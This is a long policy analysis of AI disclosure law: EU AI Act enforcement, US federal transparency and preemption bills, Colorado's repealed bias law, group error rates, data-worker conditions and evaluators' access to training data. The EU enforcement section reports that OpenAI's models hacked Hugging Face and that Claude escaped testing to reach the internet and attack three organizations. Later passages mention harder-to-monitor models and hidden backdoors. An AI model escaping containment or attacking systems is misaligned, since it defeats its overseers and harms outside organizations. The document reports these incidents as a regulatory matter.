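The number of summaries roughly doubled between August and December. The requests probably helped, but a quarter of the 80 summaries are Microsoft's, many of them for older Phi models, and others are for models released after August. Summaries for models released before August 2025 are not due until August 2027. The lab's count of missing summaries also grew, from 20 to 46, and the share of tracked models without one stayed at slightly more than a third. Chinese developers did improve. In August the lab could find a summary from only one, MiniMax, and it has since graded summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

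Safety enforcement has turned to specific incidents from the summer: the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's models, and tests in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet and attacked three organizations. Early in October the Commission demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

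According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and each company's changes to its safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. SB 53 did not entitle California to such information about the Hugging Face hack.

Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

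The Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code gives this view some support, since its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act's reach. If the exemption applies, the AI Office may have little power over accidents in testing, which are among the events that frontier-risk advocates most want regulators to examine.

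Those advocates also doubt that the Office can check what it receives. According to Uuk, The Future Society and two other groups, joined by Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders in an open letter for full enforcement and for the capacity to verify companies' statements about computing power and test results. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Either step would make confidential reports more credible to people who can't read them.

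Any investigation could be slow, because the Commission may get more time to impose a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. Under the same rules, a company under investigation would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

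Reports up to December 6 mention no planned investigation over a missing or vague training summary. One explanation is that hacked companies are a more urgent problem than an incomplete form. Another is staffing, since *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism that the Commission enforces the Act too slowly and with too few resources. The two duties are compatible in law but can still compete for the same officials' time. There is no direct evidence that this has happened, and the Office did write to more than 30 companies about copyright in its first month of enforcement. A good test will be whether it acts over the missing domain lists, because it can prove that breach easily and without access to a model.

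## US federal bills: both kinds of disclosure in one list, or only one

Members of the US Congress have drafted one disclosure bill that, like the EU's AI Act, covers both training data and dangerous capabilities, and others that cover only copyrighted training data or only catastrophic risk. Some of these bills would also override state laws. A draft from June 2026 would have based a national standard on California's SB 53 and ended AB 2013, the state's training-data law, without replacing it.

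### What H.R. 8094 would require

Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, on March 26, 2026. The bill leaves the details to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. The FTC would have a year to write regulations, which would apply 90 days after it issued them. They would have to cover eight kinds of information:

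1. a "sufficiently detailed summary" of where the training data came from, how the company collects it, and whether it collects and keeps data from people using the model;
2. a broad description of the data's size and composition, including languages and types of demographic information;
3. the company's data governance procedures;
4. the model's purposes, foreseen risks, version history and knowledge cutoff date, and how the company monitors and responds to incidents;
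5. the languages the model supports;
6. the company's efforts to follow a federal risk-management framework, a similar standard, or a published specification of how a model should behave;
7. results on public or industry-standard benchmarks, including the model's precautions on twelve sensitive subjects;
8. the computing power used to train and run the model.

Companies would publish some of this on their own websites, and the FTC would display similar information in one place. Sensitive items, such as personal data or facts that would compromise a model's cybersecurity, would go only to the FTC. A company could comply through its system card.

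The phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" also appears in the EU's AI Act, where the European Commission turned it into a form with a list of scraped websites. Under the bill, the FTC could do the same or accept a page as short as the one OpenAI posted for California, so the novelist can't tell from the bill's text whether it would help.

Both groups' demands appear in the item on test results. Its twelve subjects include biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but also health, elections, education, hiring, and decisions about loans and housing. No state law combines these subjects in one disclosure.

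The item is limited, though, to performance on "public or industry standard benchmarks". The most informative parts of Anthropic's biology report on Mythos 5.1 were expert judgments and exercises the company designed itself. A company might satisfy H.R. 8094 with a score on a public multiple-choice test. It also wouldn't have to disclose what result would make it hold a model back, how it protects the weights, or what terms it gave outside testers.

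### Coverage, redactions and enforcement

The bill would apply to any organization that offers the use of a foundation model meeting at least one of these conditions:

- it performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a significant risk to security, the economy, public health, consumer protection or civil rights;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users;
- people download it more than 10 million times a month;
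- its training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

SB 53 has only the last of these tests. A popular chatbot that was cheap to train could therefore fall under H.R. 8094 but not SB 53. That makes sense for a bill that is partly about hiring and loans. The first condition in H.R. 8094 is vague enough to cover almost any capable model. To soften this, the bill would require the FTC to tell a company that it is covered at least 14 days before taking action against it.

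The bill exempts "fully open-source" models but doesn't define the term. Many companies call a model open-source when they have released only its weights. By that definition, DeepSeek would be exempt, although it has disclosed little about its data. If "fully" means that the data and code are public too, few models would qualify, and readers could already inspect their data. Even under that definition, the exemption would suit weapons tests poorly. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the results matter at least as much as for a closed model.

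Companies could redact what they must to protect security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law, but they would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets, but H.R. 8094 has no such clause. Beyer nonetheless told Bloomberg Government that he didn't want companies "giving away their secret sauce" (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). The FTC might protect trade secrets in its regulations, and the words "summary" and "broad description" already allow a good deal of vagueness. But if the FTC required companies to name their sources, a developer could bring the same takings claim as xAI, and the government couldn't point to a trade-secret clause in reply.

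The redaction clause is also flawed from a regulator's point of view because it applies to what companies send the FTC as well as to what they publish. The agency might therefore never see a passage that a company removed for security reasons.

The FTC would treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, and it can seek a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each one. That is about twenty times the maximum under AB 2013. The bill gives individuals no right to sue.

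### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Beyer had introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023) with Anna Eshoo, then a representative from California.

| | 2023 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the list | The FTC must consider each item | The FTC must include each item |
| Copyright | Information that owners need to enforce their rights | Not mentioned |
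| Data labeling | How the company labeled its data and checked the labels | Not mentioned |
| Filtering | How the company edited or filtered its data | "Data governance procedures" |
| Weapons and security tests | Biological or chemical synthesis; cybersecurity | Four kinds of weapons; cybersecurity; national security; critical infrastructure |
| Incidents | Not mentioned | Monitoring and response procedures |
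| User threshold | 30,000 a month | 10 million a month |
| Open-source models | The FTC considers separate rules | Exempt if "fully" open-source |
| Redactions | No provision | Security, public safety, compliance with federal law |
| Money for the FTC | $10 million, then $3 million a year | None |

Between its 2023 and 2026 versions, the bill lost items on harm-focused advocates' list and gained items on the frontier-risk list. That looks more like a trade than anything in the history of AB 2013 or SB 53. The 2023 bill opened with findings about copyright lawsuits and required the FTC to consult the Register of Copyrights, but the 2026 bill does neither.

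It still isn't good evidence of a trade. Adding nuclear weapons to a list of test subjects didn't require Beyer to remove anything about copyright. Beyer told Bloomberg Government that the sponsors had talked to the model developers and tried to "minimize objections". The copyright suits alone gave those developers reason to object to the copyright item. The data provisions also became stronger in one respect, because the FTC could no longer leave out the sources of training data altogether.

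### Who endorsed it and who objected

The bill's endorsers come from both sides. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026) lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Mental Health America, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which also backed California against xAI. The announcement presents the bill as useful both to consumers and to artists, who have "very limited insight into training data".

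Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Bloomberg Government that transparency gives companies a reason to compete on safety and privacy. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called transparency a "foundational piece" of any national framework. TechNet, which had wanted to narrow AB 2013, said it supported federal transparency rules in general.

Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, thought the bill was designed to "create further avenues for litigation". If other opponents share that fear, dropping the copyright item didn't persuade them. Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist now at the Abundance Institute, expected companies to be wary of an agency that critics accuse of being politicized.

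None of the supporters or critics whom Bloomberg Government quoted discussed the items missing from the bill. SAG-AFTRA's endorsement doesn't show that it was content to lose the copyright item, because the union has also supported bills that would go much further.

### Proposals that cover one side

Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposes disclosure rules for only the largest developers, suggesting thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each developer would publish a safety framework covering the risks from weapons and from models that act against their developers' wishes, and a system card summarizing its tests and safeguards. Lying about compliance would be illegal. The proposed disclosures don't include training data.

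The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach in much more detail. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, and adds yearly audits. It would fix two of SB 53's weaknesses:

- A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the full version to a new official in the Commerce Department.
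- A stolen copy of a model's weights, or a loss of control, would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face hack would probably have qualified.

Two copyright bills, by contrast, would require disclosure only of training data. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena from the clerk of a federal court if they believe in good faith that a developer used their work. The developer would have to hand over copies of the works, or records detailed enough to identify them. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced a House version in January 2026.

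The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would require a company to file a notice with the Copyright Office about the copyrighted works in its training data before releasing a model. The notices would be public.

The TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act would each help the novelist more than H.R. 8094 would. Under the TRAIN Act, as under California's failed AB 412, the copyright owner has to ask first. The novelist would not have to ask under the CLEAR Act, but EFF's objection about identifying owners applies more strongly to it.

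| Item | H.R. 8094 | Anthropic's proposal | FRONTIER Act | TRAIN Act | CLEAR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Public summary | None | None | Records for the owner of a work | Public notice of copyrighted works |
| Size and composition of data | Broad description | None | None | None | None |
| Tests on loans, hiring and health | Benchmark results | None | None | None | None |
| Tests on weapons | Benchmark results | Summary in a system card | Results of risk assessments | None | None |
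| Thresholds and safeguards | None | Published framework | Published framework, with audits | None | None |
| Incidents | Company's procedures | None | Report to government within 72 hours | None | None |
| Redaction of trade secrets | No express right | Allowed for sensitive information | Allowed, but government gets the full text | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Anthropic and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors leave out training data, and Welch and Schiff leave out dangerous capabilities, but these omissions don't show that any of them would trade one kind of disclosure for the other. A copyright bill omits bioweapons because they are outside its subject, and its supporters can address AI safety in a separate bill. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, cosponsored the TRAIN Act and then, in September 2025, joined Richard Blumenthal in a bill to make developers submit advanced models to federal testing.

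### Preemption as a bargain over disclosure

Under federal preemption, a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. A bill's sponsors therefore have to decide which state disclosure laws to replace, which to abolish and which to leave alone.

The first big attempt, a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, made no such distinctions. The House passed it in May 2025, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Jung (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that President Trump called for a single federal standard in November and a month later signed an executive order toward a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Jung argued that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise.

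In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan offered a draft Great American AI Act that would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize", and lists AB 2013 among those it would "preempt". The bill didn't distinguish between the two words, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out, but federal duties would have replaced only the three frontier laws, leaving nothing in place of AB 2013.

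| Proposal | AB 2013 | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Overridden for three years, with no replacement | Overridden for three years, replaced by federal duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably survives | Overridden with no end date, replaced by federal duties |
| H.R. 8094 | Survives | Survive |

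(H.R. 8094 has no clause that overrides state laws.)

Trahan's office justified ending AB 2013 by noting that start-ups and open-source developers have to comply with it. That is a reason to exempt small developers, but not OpenAI and Google. The office said reporting would be concentrated "at the frontier level", but none of the frontier duties it listed concerns data sources.

The draft would have preserved copyright law, so the novelist could still have sued. Losing the vague summaries would have made little difference to the novelist. It would have mattered more that, for three years, California probably couldn't have tightened AB 2013 or revived AB 412.

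The draft also offered frontier-risk advocates more than most states had. Large developers would have had to hire licensed outside organizations to check their compliance twice a year and judge whether their frameworks were adequate, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Yet several of the people and groups most likely to welcome this turned it down:

- Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the focus on catastrophic risk, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Steinhauser named child safety and consumer protection as areas where states did more.
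- Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI also ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it.
- Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of its preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, wanted Congress to fix it rather than drop it.

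NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported the effort in general but objected to the audits and data-sharing duties, which it said could put trade secrets at risk.

ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) combines both groups' concerns in one argument. Only developers hold the training records, and when a system causes harm, those records are often the only evidence of what went wrong. A state that can't regulate development therefore can't properly investigate a biased hiring tool, protect an artist's work or check a frontier model's safeguards. ARI overstates this a little, because outsiders can sometimes detect discrimination by testing a finished system. But the argument explains why a group that wants frontier rules would also defend a law about data.

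These refusals are some of the better evidence that frontier-risk advocates wouldn't simply give up data disclosure for a capability law. But the same groups also wanted states to stay free to pass stronger frontier laws, so the refusals don't prove solidarity. Most of their public objections were to preemption as a whole, of which AB 2013 was only a small part.

The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, has a much narrower preemption clause that covers only disclosure, auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. AB 2013 should survive because an ordinary summary of data sources doesn't concern catastrophic risk. A state rule requiring developers to disclose whether they had removed dangerous biology papers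 from their training data would probably be preempted, because the clause covers facts about training that bear on such risks.

The clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations". A court could read "new" as exempting laws already in force, which would defeat the sponsors' stated purpose.

Representative Scott Peters, who backed both versions, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). He didn't say whether they were the reason the sponsors stopped trying to override AB 2013.

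H.R. 8094 was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the same committee. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17.

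Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If its preemption clause is as broad as the June draft's, AB 2013 will be at risk again.

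## Group performance and data workers: disclosures that general-purpose AI laws mostly omit

Harm-focused advocates also want to know how often a model makes mistakes for different groups and how companies treat the people who label and rate its data. Among the federal bills, H.R. 8094 comes closest to covering mistakes by group, since its disclosures include benchmark results on hiring and loans and a description of demographic information in the data. No federal bill described so far covers the treatment of data workers. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent AI systems from discriminating but repealed it before it took effect.

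### An average that hides a group

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen 1,000 qualified applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Group B | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% |

The tool's maker could truthfully advertise an error rate of 7.5%, even though the tool is six times as likely to fail a qualified person from group B as one from group A. A useful disclosure would give the error rate for each group, the number of people tested, where the test data came from and what counts as an error. The definition matters because a tool can also pass unqualified people, and the groups might have equal rates of one kind of error but not the other.

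Figures for small groups are unreliable. If ten of the applicants from group B are women over 50 and the tool wrongly rejects three of them, the true wrongful rejection rate for such women could be from about 7% to 65%. Reporting results for combinations such as age and race, as the model cards proposal recommends, therefore requires large test sets.

New York City already requires something similar for hiring tools. Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires employers to publish a summary of a yearly independent audit that compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. The audit compares selection rates rather than accuracy because employers seldom learn whether the people they rejected would have done the job well.

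A chatbot is harder to test because it answers questions on almost anything, usually without knowing who is asking, and many of its answers aren't simply right or wrong. The tester also has to decide whether to measure how it treats its users or how it treats the people they ask it to write about. It might give worse medical advice to someone who writes in a minority dialect, or write a weaker reference for a person with a foreign name, whoever requests it. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

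None of the 100 indicators in the 2025 transparency index is specifically about performance by group. Wan and colleagues report that IBM earned its point for risk tests partly with a score of 0.85 for discrimination, where higher is better. A speaker of a minority dialect can't tell from that single number how well IBM's model would serve them.

Given this difficulty, developers have reason to choose a few common uses, such as summarizing résumés or answering health questions, and report results by group for those. Dangerous-capability tests also cover only a few tasks of a very wide range, and developers still run them. A company that builds a hiring product on a chatbot's model can test that product much more thoroughly.

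### What Colorado would have required

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers (the businesses that use the systems) would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". They also had duties to disclose information:

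| Disclosure | Who makes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Types of training data, known limits, and how the developer tested for performance and discrimination | Developer | Deployers |
| Kinds of high-risk system, and how the company manages the risk of discrimination | Both | The public |
| Yearly assessment of discrimination risks, performance measures and monitoring | Deployer | The attorney general, on request |
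| Notice that a system has caused discrimination | Both | The attorney general |
| Reasons for an unfavorable decision | Deployer | The person affected |

The act didn't require anyone to publish error rates by group. In the hiring example, the tool's maker would have described its tests to the employer, and the attorney general could have asked for the documents. A rejected applicant from group B would have received reasons for that one decision but would not have learned about the 30% figure.

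The act also excluded most ordinary chatbot use. It exempted systems that answer questions in natural language and are subject to a policy against discriminatory content, unless they played a substantial part in a covered decision.

### The delay, the lawsuit and the repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it. They couldn't agree on changes in their 2025 session, and in a special session later that year they only delayed the start date from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

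xAI sued on April 9, 2026, making six constitutional claims that drew on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*). It called the act an attempt to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as quoted in Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). The US Justice Department intervened on April 24. It was the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026).

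The U.S. Department of Justice raised two equal-protection objections to the act in *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*. It argued that the act forced companies to discriminate by requiring them to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes. It also objected that the act excused some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

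Both parts challenge the duty to prevent discrimination. They would have much less force against a law that only required companies to report error rates, because a company could comply by publishing its figures without changing anything else. Such a law would still face a compelled-speech claim, though error rates are plain facts.

Colorado's legislators could therefore have dropped the duty and kept the disclosures about testing, but they replaced the whole act with SB 26-189, which Polis signed on May 14. The table draws on Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, and a Taiwanese news summary, 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*.

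| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Impact assessments | Yearly | None |
| What developers give deployers | Types of training data, limits, and tests for discrimination | Categories of training data, intended uses, known limits, instructions |
| After an unfavorable decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
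| Start date | June 30, 2026; never took effect | January 1, 2027 |

The training-data item was kept, but the item on discrimination tests was apparently dropped. A developer that knows its tool works poorly for a particular group may have to report this as a known limit. This gives developers a reason not to test for such failures, since they have nothing to report if they never test.

The January 1 start date still stood as of November 20 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), but enforcement may begin later. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's ongoing suit. Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

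Business and advocacy groups are still arguing over the detailed rules. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asks that the rules include a grace period of at least twelve months. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay have asked for stronger rules.

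Businesses worried about cost opposed the Colorado act, as did critics who saw it as ideological. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between those businesses and groups that wanted more regulation, particularly for consumers. There is no sign that anyone traded group-performance disclosure for weapons tests. The ideological objection has outlasted the act. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that in July 2026, two months after the act's repeal, a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

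### Performance by group in the EU

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, ask for much more about groups than its rules for general-purpose models:

| | High-risk system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for particular groups | In the technical documentation and, "when appropriate", in the instructions for deployers | No specific requirement |
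| Bias in the data | The developer must look for it and address it | The developer documents how it looked for it |
| What the public can see | The instructions for most such systems, in an EU database | The training-data summary, without error rates |

The high-risk rules are the better model for disclosing group performance, since a job applicant or a journalist could in principle look up the figures. The phrase "when appropriate" gives developers some room to omit the figures, though they would find it hard to argue that disclosure is inappropriate for a tool that ranks people.

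EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay implementation of the AI Act, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes. The delay mainly affects the high-risk rules, so job applicants will have to wait for them. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule in August.

In both Colorado and the EU, the rules most concerned with discrimination were delayed while rules for the developers of large models went ahead. The number of businesses affected is a simpler explanation for this than lawmakers putting frontier risk ahead of present harms. Rules on hiring, lending and insurance apply to thousands of employers, banks and insurers, many of which lobby, while SB 53 applies to only a handful of developers.

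### What data workers do and what advocates ask for

Data workers write example answers, rate a model's drafts and label harmful text so that a company can teach its systems to avoid or block it. Their advocates want companies to disclose what these workers earn, which countries they work in, what protections they have and what instructions they receive.

Much of the concern about data workers stems from reporting on Kenya. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had used workers in Nairobi, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The workers took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said its fee also had to cover premises, managers and benefits. A Wall Street Journal investigation that July, which Wan and colleagues cite, described the heavy toll on the workers.

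Complaints have continued, including in richer countries. In September 2025 the Guardian reported on people in the United States who rated answers from Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. Their pay started at $16 an hour, far more than in Nairobi, but they described shrinking deadlines and distressing material that nobody had warned them about. Reports like these show that bad conditions exist in parts of the industry, but not how common they are, because journalists tend to hear from workers with complaints and companies don't publish the figures that would put those complaints in context.

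Disclosures about data workers also matter to frontier-risk advocates. The Kenyan workers' labels helped OpenAI build a filter for harmful content, and Wan and colleagues note that companies may use human-made data to address risky behavior in models. If raters have to rush, the safeguards trained on their judgments may be worse. Publishing the raters' instructions would also show outsiders what behavior a company had tried to reward.

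### How the transparency index scores data labor

The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, found every company opaque about data labor. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) still listed data labor as an area of sustained and systemic opacity, although several companies had by then said they used no human labor to create training data.

The 2025 edition no longer gives data labor its own section. It has three indicators on the subject within data acquisition: the main sources of new human-made data, the instructions for the workers, and their treatment. For the third, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, a company must either admit that it doesn't know or give:

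- the workers' pay, in dollars or local currency;
- any country where at least a quarter of them are located;
- a description of any labor protections.

The index's model answer imagines a supplier that pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month and protects them from toxic content.

OpenAI, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI did not earn this point.

IBM earned all three points without describing any workers. It said it had acquired no new human-made data, so the questions about instructions and pay did not apply. But IBM also lists Scale, a data-labeling company, among its sources of licensed data. If people at Scale made or labeled that data earlier for somebody else, IBM's answer may be accurate, but readers won't learn what those people earned. The indicator covers only data made for the model in question, so a company can avoid these disclosures by buying existing data.

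### Why no AI disclosure law covers data workers

None of the AI disclosure laws discussed so far, in California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and the EU, requires a company to publish its data workers' pay, location or protections. Connecticut's new AI law requires a different disclosure about labor. Mills reports that employers must disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved.

Subcontracting, the most obvious explanation for the omission, makes wage information hard to collect but doesn't explain why legislators haven't asked for it. A developer may know what it pays a supplier but not what the supplier pays its staff. Google, for example, told the Guardian that its suppliers employ the raters. But a developer can require its suppliers by contract to report wages. Anthropic already promises to use only platforms that share its belief in fair pay, and it could hardly keep that promise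 without asking what workers earn.

Developers' resistance explains their low scores in the index better than it explains why the laws omit labor disclosures. Companies could fairly object to publishing detailed rating instructions, which could help rivals copy a model's behavior, but they would have a much weaker case against disclosing workers' countries or hourly wages. However, the records of AB 2013 and SB 53 show no labor disclosure requirement that industry persuaded legislators to remove.

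Legislators might also think that wages belong in labor law, which works reasonably well for a rater in California, but the state can't set a minimum wage in Nairobi. It can require companies that do business in California to disclose facts about their suppliers. The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 already makes large retailers and manufacturers publish what they do to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains. A similar duty for AI developers would not be a great departure.

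The most convincing explanation is that data workers have had little influence on these bills. Many live abroad, work through contractors and cannot vote where the laws are made. Artists also worry about how AI companies obtain data, but they have unions and associations in California, which sponsored AB 412. The California Labor Federation supported AB 2013 because employers use AI to judge job applicants and staff, not because of the people who label data. No organized group pressed for a disclosure about data workers, so companies had no need to lobby against one.

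## When dangerous-capability testing needs training data

Like artists, privacy advocates and data workers, evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities have reason to ask what went into a model. Without the training data, they may be unable to tell whether a model worked out an answer or had memorized it, or whether a company removed the hazardous material it claims to have removed.

### What evaluators would learn at each level

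*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a common way to describe how deeply outside evaluators can examine a model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. It describes three levels of training-data disclosure, much of it concerning "dual-use" information, which is useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm.

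| Level | What the company discloses to evaluators | Why they want it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Topics and sources it excluded; dual-use topics it included; subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training; a description of how the model should behave | A rough idea of what the model may know |
| Substantial | The share of the data that is dual-use; estimates of how much got past the filters; a breakdown by language and type of data | To aim their tests at what the model has probably learned |
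| Comprehensive | The dataset's composition; how the company selected, filtered and generated data, and which contractors it used; controlled queries of the dataset | To check the company's account |

A model may do badly on questions about dangerous viruses because the company excluded that subject from its training data. But if the data included many virology papers, the evaluator should suspect that the score understates the model's ability, and spend longer trying to elicit it.

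With a controlled query, the evaluator could find out, for example, how many documents in the dataset discuss a particular virus, without receiving a copy of the data. This is close to the membership access that would help the novelist. Other items at the comprehensive level, such as the mix of languages and the use of contractors, would also interest harm-focused advocates, although the proposal doesn't cover consent or wages.

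More information doesn't help evaluators much if they have no time to study it. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Data also can't replace access to the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that hidden backdoors may be very hard to find by questioning a model, even with the full dataset.

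No frontier company appears to have disclosed more than the minimal level of information about training data, though some may have done so privately. The proposal puts little pressure on them to disclose more. It combines model access, information and time into three overall access levels, and the researchers say companies could clearly reach the middle one today. But that level requires no more information about training data than the lowest one does. This is strange, because the researchers also think companies could probably manage the risks of disclosing more.

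The EU Code requires signatories to give evaluation teams training data where appropriate to the risk and the type of test. A company that prefers secrecy could read "appropriate" narrowly.

### When a model has already seen the test

Evaluators also need to know about train-test overlap, which is the extent to which a model's training data contains the questions used to test it. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of 100 questions, and 40 of those questions were in its training data. If it remembered all 40 answers, the result breaks down as follows:

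| | Questions | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| New to the model | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The 67% is a better guide to how the model would handle a new question. If the company had promised extra safeguards at 75%, the overlap would have pushed the model's score over that threshold.

The model might instead have answered 32 of the 40 familiar questions and 48 of the 60 new ones correctly. That is 80% on each part, so the overlap would have made no difference. Someone who knows only the total can't distinguish these cases. A useful disclosure would give the amount of overlap, the score on each part, and any reason to think one part was harder.

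*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways that test data can overlap with training data. Developers may scrape a published test from the web. The test may draw on sources already in the training data, such as Wikipedia. Or a company may store the questions that evaluators type into its model and later train on them, so even a secret test can leak.

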